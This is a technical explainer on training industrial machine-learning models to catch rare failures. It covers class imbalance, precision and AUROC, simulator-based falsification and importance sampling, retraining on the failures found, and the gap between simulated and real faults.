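# Simulation and federated learning for making industrial AI robust to rare failures

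## What counts as a rare failure, and why ordinary training misses it

Factories, refineries, power plants and oil fields use machine learning to detect problems such as a bearing wearing out, a crack in a casting or a reactor drifting from its set temperature. During training, a machine-learning model adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match recorded examples, so what it can recognise depends on what the plant has recorded. Plants have enormous amounts of data from healthy operation but very little from serious failures.

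Engineers have two main ways to make up for the shortage of failure recordings. One is simulation, in which a program computes how a machine would behave with a fault. Engineers train the model on the simulated recordings or use the program to search for conditions in which the model makes mistakes. The other is federated learning, in which several plants train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of recordings.

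The models concerned do four main jobs. One is to detect and diagnose faults from sensor signals such as vibration, temperature or motor current. Detection means deciding whether the machine is healthy, and diagnosis means naming the fault. According to *Agentic4PDM* (2026), which describes a system for machine diagnosis, a method can detect departures from normal behaviour without having seen a fault, but it needs labelled examples to name the fault, and those are scarce. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025), a review of machine-health monitoring, also counts missing fault samples among the field's persistent problems.

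Visual inspection models are used to detect defects in images of products. Process monitoring models track the pressures, flows and temperatures of a continuous process, such as an oil well. Learned robot control differs because the model (a "policy") turns camera images into arm movements, and the failure of concern is a failed action by the model itself.

### Three kinds of rarity

A rare failure is a fault, defect or upset with no recorded examples, or too few for a model to learn it. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) gives a rough figure for "too few". The study trained 14 detectors on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 artificial healthy and faulty examples. With fewer than about 20 faulty examples, the detectors that learned only what healthy data look like did best. Somewhere around 30 to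 50, detectors that also learned from labelled faults overtook them. Extra healthy data made little difference. The experiment assumed that the raw signals had already been reduced to two or ten useful numbers, so a model that works from raw vibration or images may well need more than 50 faulty examples.

The number of faults therefore matters more than their rate. Wheat and colleagues list a public Bosch production-line dataset of 1,183,747 examples, of which 0.6% are faulty. That is still about 7,000 faulty examples, so a particular defect is a rare failure there only if few of them show it.

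Failures can be rare in three ways, which call for different remedies. The simplest case is a known fault with few recordings. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of labelled sensor recordings from offshore wells that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras publishes. The collection has 594 real recordings of normal operation, but only six of a quick restriction in the production choke, the valve that throttles a well's flow, and four of an abrupt increase in the water and sediment that come up with the oil. Petrobras's experts know what these events look like, but a model can't learn that from six or four examples.

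A rare failure can also be a known fault that has never been recorded at a particular site. The Petrobras recordings come from 42 wells but include only four of the abrupt water increase, so at least 38 wells have no example of it. If the event occurred at one of those wells, a model trained only on that well's history would have had no example to learn from, even though the company has recorded the event elsewhere.

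The last kind is the fault nobody foresaw. The chip maker TSMC (2019) reported that a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, contained a component that its supplier had treated abnormally. The treatment created a foreign polymer that harmed the wafers. TSMC noticed only when the wafers deviated from normal yield. It estimated that the problem would reduce first-quarter revenue by about US$550 million, which it expected to recover in the next quarter. Nobody could have labelled examples of that polymer beforehand. *Federated Clustering with Unknown Local and Global Cluster Cardinalities* (2026) likewise assumes that a machine's manufacturer does not know every fault class in advance, and that the plant operators know no more than the manufacturer does.

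A system can detect an unforeseen fault even if it can't diagnose it. Some fault diagnosis methods model each fault, while others model only correct behaviour and flag whatever contradicts it. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which describes both, calls the second kind consistency-based diagnosis. Only this kind can react to a fault that no one has described. TSMC's yield figures likewise showed, but only late, that something was wrong, without showing what it was.

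### Edge cases

An edge case is an unusual but possible combination of operating conditions under which a model errs. It can occur when nothing in the plant is broken, and each condition may appear many times in the training data on its own.

A packaging trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen shows how ordinary conditions can combine to cause failures. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) used 2,535 recorded demonstrations to adapt a general-purpose robot policy to pick a transparent accessory bag from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard box. The policy could not always tell where one transparent bag ended and the next began, and it picked up several at once in 23% of failed attempts. In 65% of failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, sometimes because a small part was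 hidden under the instruction manual or the hook of a cable had caught on it. Poor camera views were behind a large share of the failures. The policy lacked experience of these awkward combinations and a good enough view of them, and more recordings of broken machinery would not have provided either.

The terminology varies. BSI's *Corner case* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines a "corner case" as a rare but plausible combination of values and an "edge case" as a single rare value. By these definitions, most of the robot's problems would be corner cases.

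### Why average-loss training neglects rare classes

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all recorded examples. Grouping the examples by class turns that average into a sum over classes, each weighted by how often it occurs. With two classes, and p for the share of faulty examples, it reads:

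average loss = p × (mean loss on faulty examples) + (1 − p) × (mean loss on healthy examples)

Suppose a sensor signal is cut into short windows and one window in 10,000 contains a fault, so the fraction of fault windows, p, is 0.0001. A model that labels every window "healthy" is right 99.99% of the time. A detector that catches the fault but raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy windows makes about 100 errors per 10,000 windows, compared with one for the first model. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025) show more generally, in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, that a classifier that always picks the majority class scores well when p is small.

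Most models train on a smoother measure, the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Suppose one window in 10,000 contains a fault and the model gives every window a fault probability of 0.0001. The loss is 9.21 on the fault window and 0.0001 on each healthy one, so the average is 0.0001 × 9.21 + 0.9999 × 0.0001, or about 0.001. Learning to recognise the fault perfectly can therefore lower the average by about 0.001 at most. Reducing the fault probability on healthy windows from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers the average by about as much, and 9,999 of every 10,000 windows train the model to do that.

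In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) found in a small experiment that an image classifier learned to tell rare classes apart last. They trained it on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The network could tell the common digits apart by training step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to tell rare classes apart, relative to common ones, grows with the square root of the imbalance. At an imbalance of 10,000 to one, telling rare classes apart would take a hundred times as long as telling common ones apart, and engineers may stop training well before then.

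The standard correction is reweighting, which multiplies each class's loss by a factor that grows as the class gets rarer. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, the one fault window counts as much as the 9,999 healthy ones together. In the digit experiment, the reweighted network was learning common and rare classes at a similar pace by step 70. The benefit tends to fade if training continues until a large network fits every example. Zhao and Thrampoulidis take this result from earlier work, and their own model reproduces it.

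Reweighting also adds no information. One fault window with a weight of 9,999 is still one window, recorded at one speed and one load, and the model may learn features of that speed and load instead of the fault. SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples by interpolating between recorded ones, has a similar limit. Ahmad and colleagues derive an error bound for it with terms that shrink only as the number of real minority examples grows, however many synthetic ones it adds. Reweighting cannot help with a fault that the site has never recorded, because that fault has no term in the training loss.

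### Recall, false alarms, precision and AUROC

Average loss and accuracy hide rare failures, so engineers judge detectors by other measures. Recall is the share of real faults that the model detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and it depends on how common faults are as well as on the detector. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the formula, again with p for the share of faulty cases:

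precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

If a machine has one fault per 10,000 cycles, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate will have a precision of just under 1%. A million cycles contain 100 faults, of which the detector catches 99, and 999,900 healthy cycles, of which it flags 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real. A maintenance crew that finds nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 will soon stop checking the alarms. To make even half the alarms real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 10,000 healthy cycles. Overlooking how rare faults are when judging a detector is an instance of the base-rate fallacy, a name that *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

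AUROC, the measure that studies of industrial detectors report most readily, does not show the problem. Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. AUROC ignores the threshold and gives the share of all pairs of one faulty and one healthy case in which the faulty case scores higher, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since each pair has one case of each kind, AUROC does not depend on the number of healthy cases per fault. The detector in the example has an AUROC of at least 0.98.

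AUROC can also be misleading about recall. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested detectors on images of real production defects, setting each threshold from 150 defect-free images with a target of at most 10% false alarms. One detector had an average AUROC of 0.974 but caught only 70.7% of the small point defects, at a false-alarm rate of 6.8%. Over three random splits of the defect-free images, its recall ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% while its AUROC barely changed, so a plant could not predict the detector's recall from AUROC alone.

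Deng also calculated how much healthy data it takes to support a claimed false-alarm rate. A rate of 1%, at 95% confidence and with no assumptions about how the scores are distributed, requires at least 299 independent healthy samples. The same calculation gives about 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000. That is a lot of images but not many machine cycles, although consecutive cycles on one machine are hardly independent. Recall is much harder to estimate because it has to be measured on faults, which are rare. The Petrobras wells have four recorded water increases, and a detector that misses more than half of such events would still catch all four about one time in twenty.

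### Why waiting for more data fails

Waiting for enough real faults to occur can take years. At one fault per 10,000 cycles, collecting 30 to 50 examples takes 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, or seven to twelve months on a machine that completes one cycle a minute around the clock. If the faults divide evenly among ten types, collecting 30 to 50 of each takes six to ten years. Few production lines run the same product on the same tooling for that long.

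Good maintenance makes failure data even scarcer. Plants replace parts before they fail, so sensors seldom record a component's last hours, which would be the most useful data for training a model. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) describes the usual record as long healthy stretches with faults that occur rarely, gradually or unpredictably. Product defects are also scarce in the data for a final inspection model, because, as Wheat and colleagues point out, earlier quality checks have already removed most bad parts by the end of the line.

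Labels cost money as well. Some defects show up only in a test that destroys the product, so a plant can test only a small sample. Running machines until they break is expensive and slow, and damaging products on purpose wastes them. Wheat and colleagues caution that artificial defects can also look different from natural ones, so a model trained on them may learn the wrong patterns.

Other plants may already have the missing recordings, but they seldom share them. Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, describe the common case of an equipment maker that services the same type of machine for many customers and has promised each of them reliability. The customers hold the recordings that would train its diagnostic model, and contracts, regulation and competition keep them from sharing. Where firms do share, the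 labels may not agree, because sites differ in their maintenance practices and in what they call a fault.

### What simulation and federated learning promise

Simulation can provide recordings of failures that have not happened. A simulator is a program that computes how a machine or process behaves and what its sensors would read. Once engineers can describe a fault to the simulator, they can run it at any load and speed, as often as they like, with a correct label attached. Petrobras did this for its wells. Vargas and colleagues have 215 simulated choke restrictions alongside six real ones, and 114 simulated water increases alongside four real ones, plus ten that experts drew by hand. In principle, simulation works as well for a known fault never recorded at the site as for one with few recordings, because engineers need to understand the fault but don't need a local example. It also suits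 edge cases, because a program can try combinations of conditions that a plant would take years to reach. It does little for a fault nobody foresaw, because someone has to think of a fault before they can simulate it. The most it can do there is give the model more varied examples of healthy operation, so that real departures stand out more clearly. Most studies use simulation this way. Fink and colleagues report that realistic models of how components degrade are so scarce that most synthetic data in the field represent healthy operation. All of these uses depend on the simulated signals resembling real ones closely enough. The difference between the two is known as the sim-to-real gap.

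Federated learning promises to let plants learn from each other's faults without sharing recordings. Each participating plant, company or machine is called a site. In the usual loop, described in *Label synchronization for Hybrid Federated Learning in manufacturing and predictive maintenance* (Llasag Rosero, Silva and colleagues, 2024), every site trains the model on its own data and uploads the result, a server combines the uploads into one model (the basic method, FedAvg, averages them), and the server sends that model back for another round. This best suits a known fault that a site has never recorded but another site has. If every site has only a few recordings of a known fault, federated learning helps when the total is large enough. Ten sites with four examples each have forty between them, which is within the range where labelled faults began to help for Wheat and colleagues. The total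 can still be too small, as with the Petrobras wells, where one company already holds the data from all 42 and has only four examples. Federated learning also can't teach a site about a fault that no site has met, but once the fault has occurred at one site and someone there has recognised and labelled it, it is no longer unforeseen for the others.

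## Searching a simulator for the conditions that break a model

The 215 choke restrictions that Petrobras simulated are all examples of a fault its engineers already knew. Engineers can also use a simulator to look for failures that nobody has described. They connect a trained model to the simulator, define what counts as a failure, and choose which conditions a program may vary. The program then varies those conditions until the model fails, so nobody has to list the bad combinations in advance.

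*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides safety validation into three tasks. Falsification looks for any scenario that breaks the system, most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable such scenario, and failure probability estimation works out how often failures would occur. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) also covers formal methods, which can prove that no failure exists but need a mathematical description of the system and work poorly on large systems. These methods usually can't handle a big neural network inside a plant simulator, so engineers treat the whole system as a black box that they can run but not inspect.

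### The parts of a search

A search needs a scenario space, which is a list of the numbers that define a simulated run, with an allowed range for each. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) uses three numbers for each box that a robot arm has to pick up (two for position and one for rotation) and one for the brightness of the light, so a scene with five boxes is a point in a 16-dimensional space. It excludes scenes where boxes overlap or lie outside the camera's view.

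Each scenario x also has a probability p(x) of occurring in service, which engineers estimate from plant records or judgement. Falsification doesn't need p(x), but the other two tasks do. If p(x) is wrong, the estimated failure rate will be wrong too, however many runs the search makes.

The model under test should run inside the simulation loop, so that its mistakes affect what happens next. Humeniuk and colleagues make this point about robot vision, where measuring a detector's accuracy on a set of images misses the failures that arise from the interaction between the detector and the arm.

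Finally, the search needs a score for how near each run came to failure. A plain pass or fail gives it nothing to follow until it has already found a failure. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain the usual score with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds:

score = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds)

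With full throttle at the start and none later, the car peaks at 119.6 in that window and the score is about 0.4, a near miss. With full throttle all the way, it reaches 120.2 and the score is about −0.2, so the run fails. Researchers call this score the run's robustness.

If a requirement has several parts, the score is normally the smallest of their margins, which can mislead the search when the signals have different scales. A margin of 5 in road speed will set the score over a margin of 500 in engine revolutions, even if the engine is relatively much closer to its limit. Engineers can rescale the signals if they know the range of each.

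### Why grids and random sampling miss rare combinations

The simplest search tries every point on a grid. The simulated car takes seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. Trying ten values for each of these ten inputs would take ten billion runs, or over 300 years at one run a second. Trying only the minimum and maximum of each would take 1,024 runs. That smaller grid includes full throttle, but it would miss failures at medium settings. For example, for a requirement about holding first gear, one team's hint steers its search tool towards 35% throttle, then 0%, then 50%.

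Random sampling draws each scenario from p(x), or uniformly if there is no p(x). If a share P of scenarios fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N runs is 1 − (1 − P)^N. If P is 3.2 in 100,000, the chance of seeing a failure in 1,500 runs is less than 5%, and raising it to 95% takes about 95,000 runs.

Random sampling can miss a failure that has a simple cause. The *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools whose test problems include the car. Holding the throttle down is enough to get the car past 120, but random sampling never did so in ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each. Several throttle settings have to be near the maximum while the brake is nearly off, and random draws seldom produce that combination.

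### Falsification by optimization

Falsification tries to minimise the score. The program runs a scenario, changes it a little, runs it again and keeps the change if the score fell. It stops when the score drops below zero or the budget runs out.

A search that accepts only changes that lower its score can get stuck far from any failure, at a point where every small change raises the score. Simulated annealing, one of the standard methods that Corso and colleagues describe, therefore sometimes accepts a worse score. It keeps a change that raises the score by d with probability exp(−β × d), so a larger β means it keeps fewer bad changes. With β = 2, it keeps a change that raises the score by 0.5 about 37% of the time. Genetic algorithms instead work on a population of scenarios, combining the best ones and randomly altering the results.

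When each run is slow, a fast approximation of the simulator helps. The tool FReaK fits a simple model to the runs so far, calculates which input should come nearest to failure in that model, and then tries the input on the real simulator. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead had a language model propose each input from a prompt containing the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the last ten runs with their scores.

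The table gives some of the results they report. Those for FReaK and random sampling come from the 2025 competition. Each cell shows the number of successful attempts out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of runs those attempts took. The language model could use at most 100 runs per attempt, and the other methods 1,500.

| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
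| Car stays at or below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| Gearbox holds first gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 1 (923) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| Levitating magnet settles after its target moves | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| Steam condenser keeps its pressure within limits | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

The language model could infer from the word "throttle" how to make a car go fast, so it succeeded on the first run every time. These benchmarks have been public for years, so its training data may also have included solutions. It did much worse where the names gave no hint, and random sampling beat it on the magnet. FReaK did well on all four, but *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that in the 2024 competition FReaK could not break a fuel-control requirement that a tool based on decision trees did break. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner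 for 2026.

### Importance sampling

Falsification shows that a failure is possible but not how often to expect it, and a plant will treat a failure that happens weekly differently from one that happens once a century. The obvious estimate is to draw N scenarios from p(x) and count the share that fail. Each run is then a biased coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability P, so the standard error of the estimated share is √(P(1 − P)/N). Dividing by P gives the relative error, which for small P is close to:

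relative error ≈ 1 / √(N × P)

If a model fails with probability P, N simulated runs produce N × P failures on average. The relative error in an estimate of P depends on that number, so a 10% error takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and 100 failures take about 280,000.

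Suppose a controller faces a single disturbance x, such as a swing in feed pressure, that is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from its mean. If the controller fails whenever x exceeds 4, its failure probability P is 3.17 in 100,000. Estimating P with a 10% error requires N × P = 100, where N is the number of runs, so N = 100 / 0.0000317, or about 3.2 million.

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a distribution q(x) chosen to make failures common, instead of from the original distribution p(x). It corrects for this by counting each failing run as p(x)/q(x) failures, and the estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs, N. The estimate is correct on average because each scenario is drawn with probability q(x) and weighted by p(x)/q(x), and q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x).

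For the controller, let q(x) be a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on 4. About half of all runs now fail. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the weight:

p(x)/q(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x)

A failure at x = 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one at x = 5 as 0.000006. To see how many runs this needs, start with the variance of one run's contribution, which is the average of its square minus P². Runs that don't fail contribute nothing, so the average square is the integral of p(x)²/q(x) over x above 4, which equals the integral of p(x) × exp(8 − 4x). Completing the square turns that product into exp(16) times a normal curve centred on −4. The part of that curve above 4 lies more than 8 standard deviations from its centre and has an area of 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. So:

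average square = exp(16) × 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁹

Subtracting P², which is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, leaves a variance of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, or about 4.5P². The squared relative error after N runs is 4.5/N. For a 10% error, this must equal 0.01, so N ≈ 450, about 7,000 times fewer runs than plain sampling needs.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the controller also fails when x falls below −4, so that the true failure probability is 6.3 in 100,000. Sampling around 4 would almost never produce such a value, so the estimate would settle at 3.2 in 100,000 with a small error bar, and nothing in the output would show that half the failures were missing. Stretching q(x) to cover both failure regions would waste many samples on the values between them, as *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) illustrates.

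A partial safeguard is to draw a small share ε of the scenarios from a distribution that covers the whole space, as the legged-robot study does. If that distribution is p(x) itself, no weight can exceed 1/ε, so one unexpected rare scenario can't dominate the estimate. Weights are a particular problem in long runs with a new disturbance at each time step, because the weights of the steps multiply. Fifty steps with a weight of 1.2 each give the run a total weight of about 9,100.

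### The cross-entropy method and splitting

In principle there is a perfect q(x). It would draw only failing scenarios, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every weight would then equal P, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can write this distribution down without already knowing P and every failing scenario, but the cross-entropy method approaches it in rounds:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios, say, from the current distribution (at first p(x) itself) and run them.
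2. Pick out the 100 that came nearest to failure. If more than 100 failed, pick all the failures.
3. Fit the distribution to the chosen scenarios, counting each with its weight p(x)/q(x).
4. Repeat until the chosen scenarios are all failures, then use the fitted distribution for importance sampling.

The method is named after cross-entropy, the measure that the third step uses to make the fitted distribution as close as possible to the ideal one. In the controller example, if the fit moves only the centre, the centre goes from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.2. Those three rounds take 3,000 runs, and about 450 more reduce the error to 10%.

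Real scenario spaces have many more dimensions, which makes the distribution harder to fit. A normal distribution over 100 inputs has 5,050 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from 100 chosen scenarios. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) instead uses a mixture of simpler distributions, each capturing variation along only a few directions. The mixture can also cover several separate failure regions if some early scenarios land near each one.

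Splitting methods need no fitted distribution and break one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. For the controller, the chance that the disturbance exceeds 4 is the chance that it exceeds 1.28, times the chance that it exceeds 2.33 given that it already exceeds 1.28, and so on through 3.09 and 3.72. The first four steps each have a probability of 0.1 and the last, from 3.72 to 4, about 0.32, so the product is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000. In practice the program runs 1,000 scenarios and keeps the 100 nearest to failure. It makes slightly altered copies of these, discarding any that fall back below the level the 100 had reached, until it has 1,000 scenarios again. Then it repeats the process.

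If all the copies were independent, splitting would take about 19,000 runs for a 10% error, which is more than importance sampling needs in this example. Real copies resemble each other, so the actual number is higher. But splitting doesn't require guessing the shape of the failure region.

### Adaptive stress testing

Disturbances that unfold over time are hard to search because every time step adds dimensions to an already large scenario space. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each time step, the agent chooses a disturbance, the simulator moves forward one step, and the agent receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward. The agent also receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

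Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to a failure has the highest total. If disturbances are normally distributed, a disturbance of x standard deviations lowers the total by x²/2. One disturbance of 4 standard deviations lowers it by 8, while four successive disturbances of 1.5 lower it by 4.5 altogether. The four smaller disturbances are about 33 times as likely, so if either sequence would break the controller, the agent gets a higher total by finding the smaller ones. An engineer who tested only single large disturbances would miss this more probable failure.

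The best-known system Lee and colleagues tested was a prototype for preventing mid-air collisions. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ship control systems, with several simulators running together. The method finds one or a few likely failures but doesn't give a failure rate, which would require adding up the probabilities of every path that ends in failure, including many unlikely ones.

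Corso and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can need many runs and careful tuning. Newer results are more encouraging, at least on small problems. CRLFal, which entered the falsification competition in 2026, trains an agent on rewards that track how each moment of a run contributes to breaking the requirement. It broke all ten of the car's requirements in every attempt, taking between 13 and 53 runs on average. However, it looks for any failure, not the most likely one.

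### Searches on industrial systems

The competition's steam condenser is the closest of these benchmarks to process control. A neural network controls it and must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35 while the steam flow varies between 3.99 and 4.01. In 2026, four tools and random sampling each made ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulation runs, and none found a failure. FReaK did not take part that year, but in 2025 it found a failure in all ten attempts, after 45 runs on average.

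The comparison isn't entirely fair, because one track of the competition lets each team choose the shape of its input signals, and FReaK's choice may have helped. But the condenser does have a failure that a search can find. The condenser has also long been difficult to break, and *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) left it out of a comparison because at most one tool in the 2023 competition had broken it.

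Humeniuk and colleagues rebuilt the robot cells for two industrial pick-and-place tasks in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, a simulator that renders realistic images, and trained a vision model on images from it. A genetic algorithm then varied the boxes and the lighting. It scored each scene by adding the vision model's largest error in locating a box to its largest error in judging a box's rotation, so a scene that nearly made the model fail scored higher than an easy one. On average, 31% of the generated tests made the robot fail, and the search found 25% to 50% more failures than random sampling did. That gain is modest compared with the competition results, probably because failures were not very rare in these cells.

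*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) tested three screw detectors from the Danish Technological Institute, whose robots take old laptops apart for resale. The tests added a soft-edged patch of colour to photographs instead of simulating the physics. Seven numbers set the patch's position, radius and softness, and how much it shifted blue, green and red. A genetic algorithm searched for small, faint patches that still made the detector miss, misplace or mislabel a screw or another part.

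The algorithm and random sampling each tried 20,000 patches per image. Of the algorithm's final patches, 26.3%, 23.3% and 10.4% caused failures in the three detectors respectively, compared with 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5% for random sampling. The algorithm's patches were also fainter. But the study gives no probability for each patch, so these percentages don't show how often the robot would fail on a real bench.

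### Retraining on the failures found

Once a search has found failures, the next step is to train the model on them. *Digital reality* describes two ways to generate more training examples from each failure. One is to create examples close to the known errors instead of uniformly across the affected classes. The other is to create pairs that differ in a single parameter but belong to different classes, which shows the model where the boundary between those classes lies.

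Humeniuk and colleagues retrained their vision models on images from the failed tests, which fixed 99% of the failures. In the remaining failures, they found flaws in the design of the robot application, which vision training could not have fixed. The 99% is a weak measure of progress because it counts failures whose images the models had just been trained on. Their test on real photographs is better evidence. The retrained models had never seen a real image, yet they scored 0.91 and 0.82 out of 1 for finding and outlining objects on the two tasks. Models trained only on real images scored 0.80 and 0.75.

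A model can adapt to the search method. A genetic algorithm tends to return clusters of similar scenes, and a model can learn to handle those scenes while staying weak elsewhere. A team that improves its detector and rechecks it only against stored failures can then see a nearly perfect result even though a new search would find more failures. Isaku and colleagues took the patches their search had found for the weakest detector and tested them on the strongest, which had learned from more varied images. Only 0.8% caused a failure. When the search targeted the strongest detector directly, on the same 25 photographs, 15.2% of the patches it found did.

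So engineers have to repeat the search on each new version of the model, preferably with a different algorithm or starting point, and should keep some of the failures out of training. They also need to recheck ordinary performance, because a training set full of strange scenes no longer reflects the plant's normal mix. Some methods build this repetition into training. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes one in which a robot's control policy and an adversary that disturbs it learn at the same time. The policy faces new disturbances as it improves, but only the kinds the adversary can produce.

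### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no failures, the model may be sound or the search may have been too weak, and it is hard to tell which. For the steam condenser, Part-X, a tool in the same competition that also estimates how much of the input space fails, gave a failing share of zero on the track where FReaK had found failures. Such estimates depend on assumptions, as do the simpler bounds that engineers calculate from a run of tests without failures. It helps to try the same search on a model with a known weakness, because if the search misses that weakness, an empty result is little evidence that another model is sound.

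A search also can't test conditions outside its scenario space. In the robot cells that Humeniuk and colleagues simulated, every box lay flat because the search could rotate it only about the vertical axis, and the simulator converted camera pixels into positions with a perfect calibration. The search therefore could not have tested a tilted box or a misaligned camera, however many simulations it ran. Whatever a search finds or rules out is also established only for the simulator, and the model may fail there but work in the plant, or the reverse.

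## How simulated faults differ from real ones

A model that diagnoses simulated faults well can still do badly on real ones. In *A domain adaptation neural network for digital twin-supported fault diagnosis*, Chen, Fu and Zeng (2025) describe an example from their group's earlier work. The group built a digital twin of a robot (a simulator fitted to that particular machine) and trained a model on its output. The model correctly diagnosed 96% of new simulated recordings but, because of the sim-to-real gap, only 69% of recordings from the real robot.

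### Where the gap comes from

Simulated faults differ from real ones partly because simulations leave out some of the physics. Braig, Mauthe and Zeiler (2025), in *A Study on the Use of Simulation Data for Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis*, simulated damaged bearings by treating the bearing and its support as one mass on a damped spring. This model can't reproduce all the frequencies at which the many parts of a real machine vibrate.

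A simulator can also contain the right mechanism with the wrong parameter values, such as too little friction or too light a part. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a way to distinguish this problem from a missing mechanism. Engineers send the same commands to the simulator and the machine, adjust the parameters until the responses match, and then test at other speeds and loads. If the responses no longer match, the simulator may lack a mechanism that no parameter value can supply.

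Sensors and logging add differences unrelated to the machine. In *FactoryNet*, Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) found one in their own simulated robot data, where the software logged each commanded joint position one control step, or 8 milliseconds, ahead of the measured position. For a joint turning at 0.96 radians per second, this adds a false error of 0.44 degrees. Healthy simulated runs therefore had tracking errors (the gap between a joint's commanded and measured positions) three to six times larger than those in healthy real runs.

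Real recordings also vary in ways that simulators leave out. Petersen and colleagues trained a classifier on healthy runs of one robot to identify which of four recording sessions each run came from. It averaged 86% accuracy, against 25% for guessing, and still reached 82% after they removed differences in duration, speed and signal level. A model trained only on simulated data without this variation may classify it as a fault.

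The gap between simulated and real faults also depends on operating conditions. In *Simulation-to-Reality Domain Adaptation for Motor Fault Detection*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated the current of a motor whose rotor sits off-centre, and trained a model to estimate how far off-centre it was. On a real motor, the model's typical error was 6.8 percentage points without a load and more than 20 with one.

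### Task stages transferred from simulation, but faults did not

*FactoryNet* contains 56,591 runs of industrial machines, of which 14,847 are real and 41,744 simulated. Most of the real runs come from two robot arms in a laboratory, a UR3 and a KUKA KR10, and the rest from three public datasets. The laboratory team produced faults by hand or in software. They bolted weights to a robot link, sanded down screw threads, put eight layers of towels under the base and programmed the gripper to let go mid-movement.

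The simulated runs show five robot arms doing pick-and-place work. The simulator injected six kinds of fault, including extra payload, collisions and gripper failures, each at a random moment during the stages where it could occur. A filter then discarded every fault run that left no measurable trace. A dropped part, an emergency stop or a torque more than 15% above the healthy range, for example, counted as a trace. Of the 37,500 fault runs, 6,072 failed the checks, 5,138 of them because they left no trace.

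The filter ensures that every labelled fault has a physical effect, but it also favours faults that are easy to detect. If a detector caught every published fault and none of the faults that left no trace, its recall would be 100% on the published data and 86% with the traceless faults included. The filter also removes some types of fault more than others. On the simulated UR3, all 1,250 gripper releases passed, but only 439 of 1,250 cases of badly timed motor current did. The filter is most likely to remove faint early faults, which a maintenance team would most like to catch.

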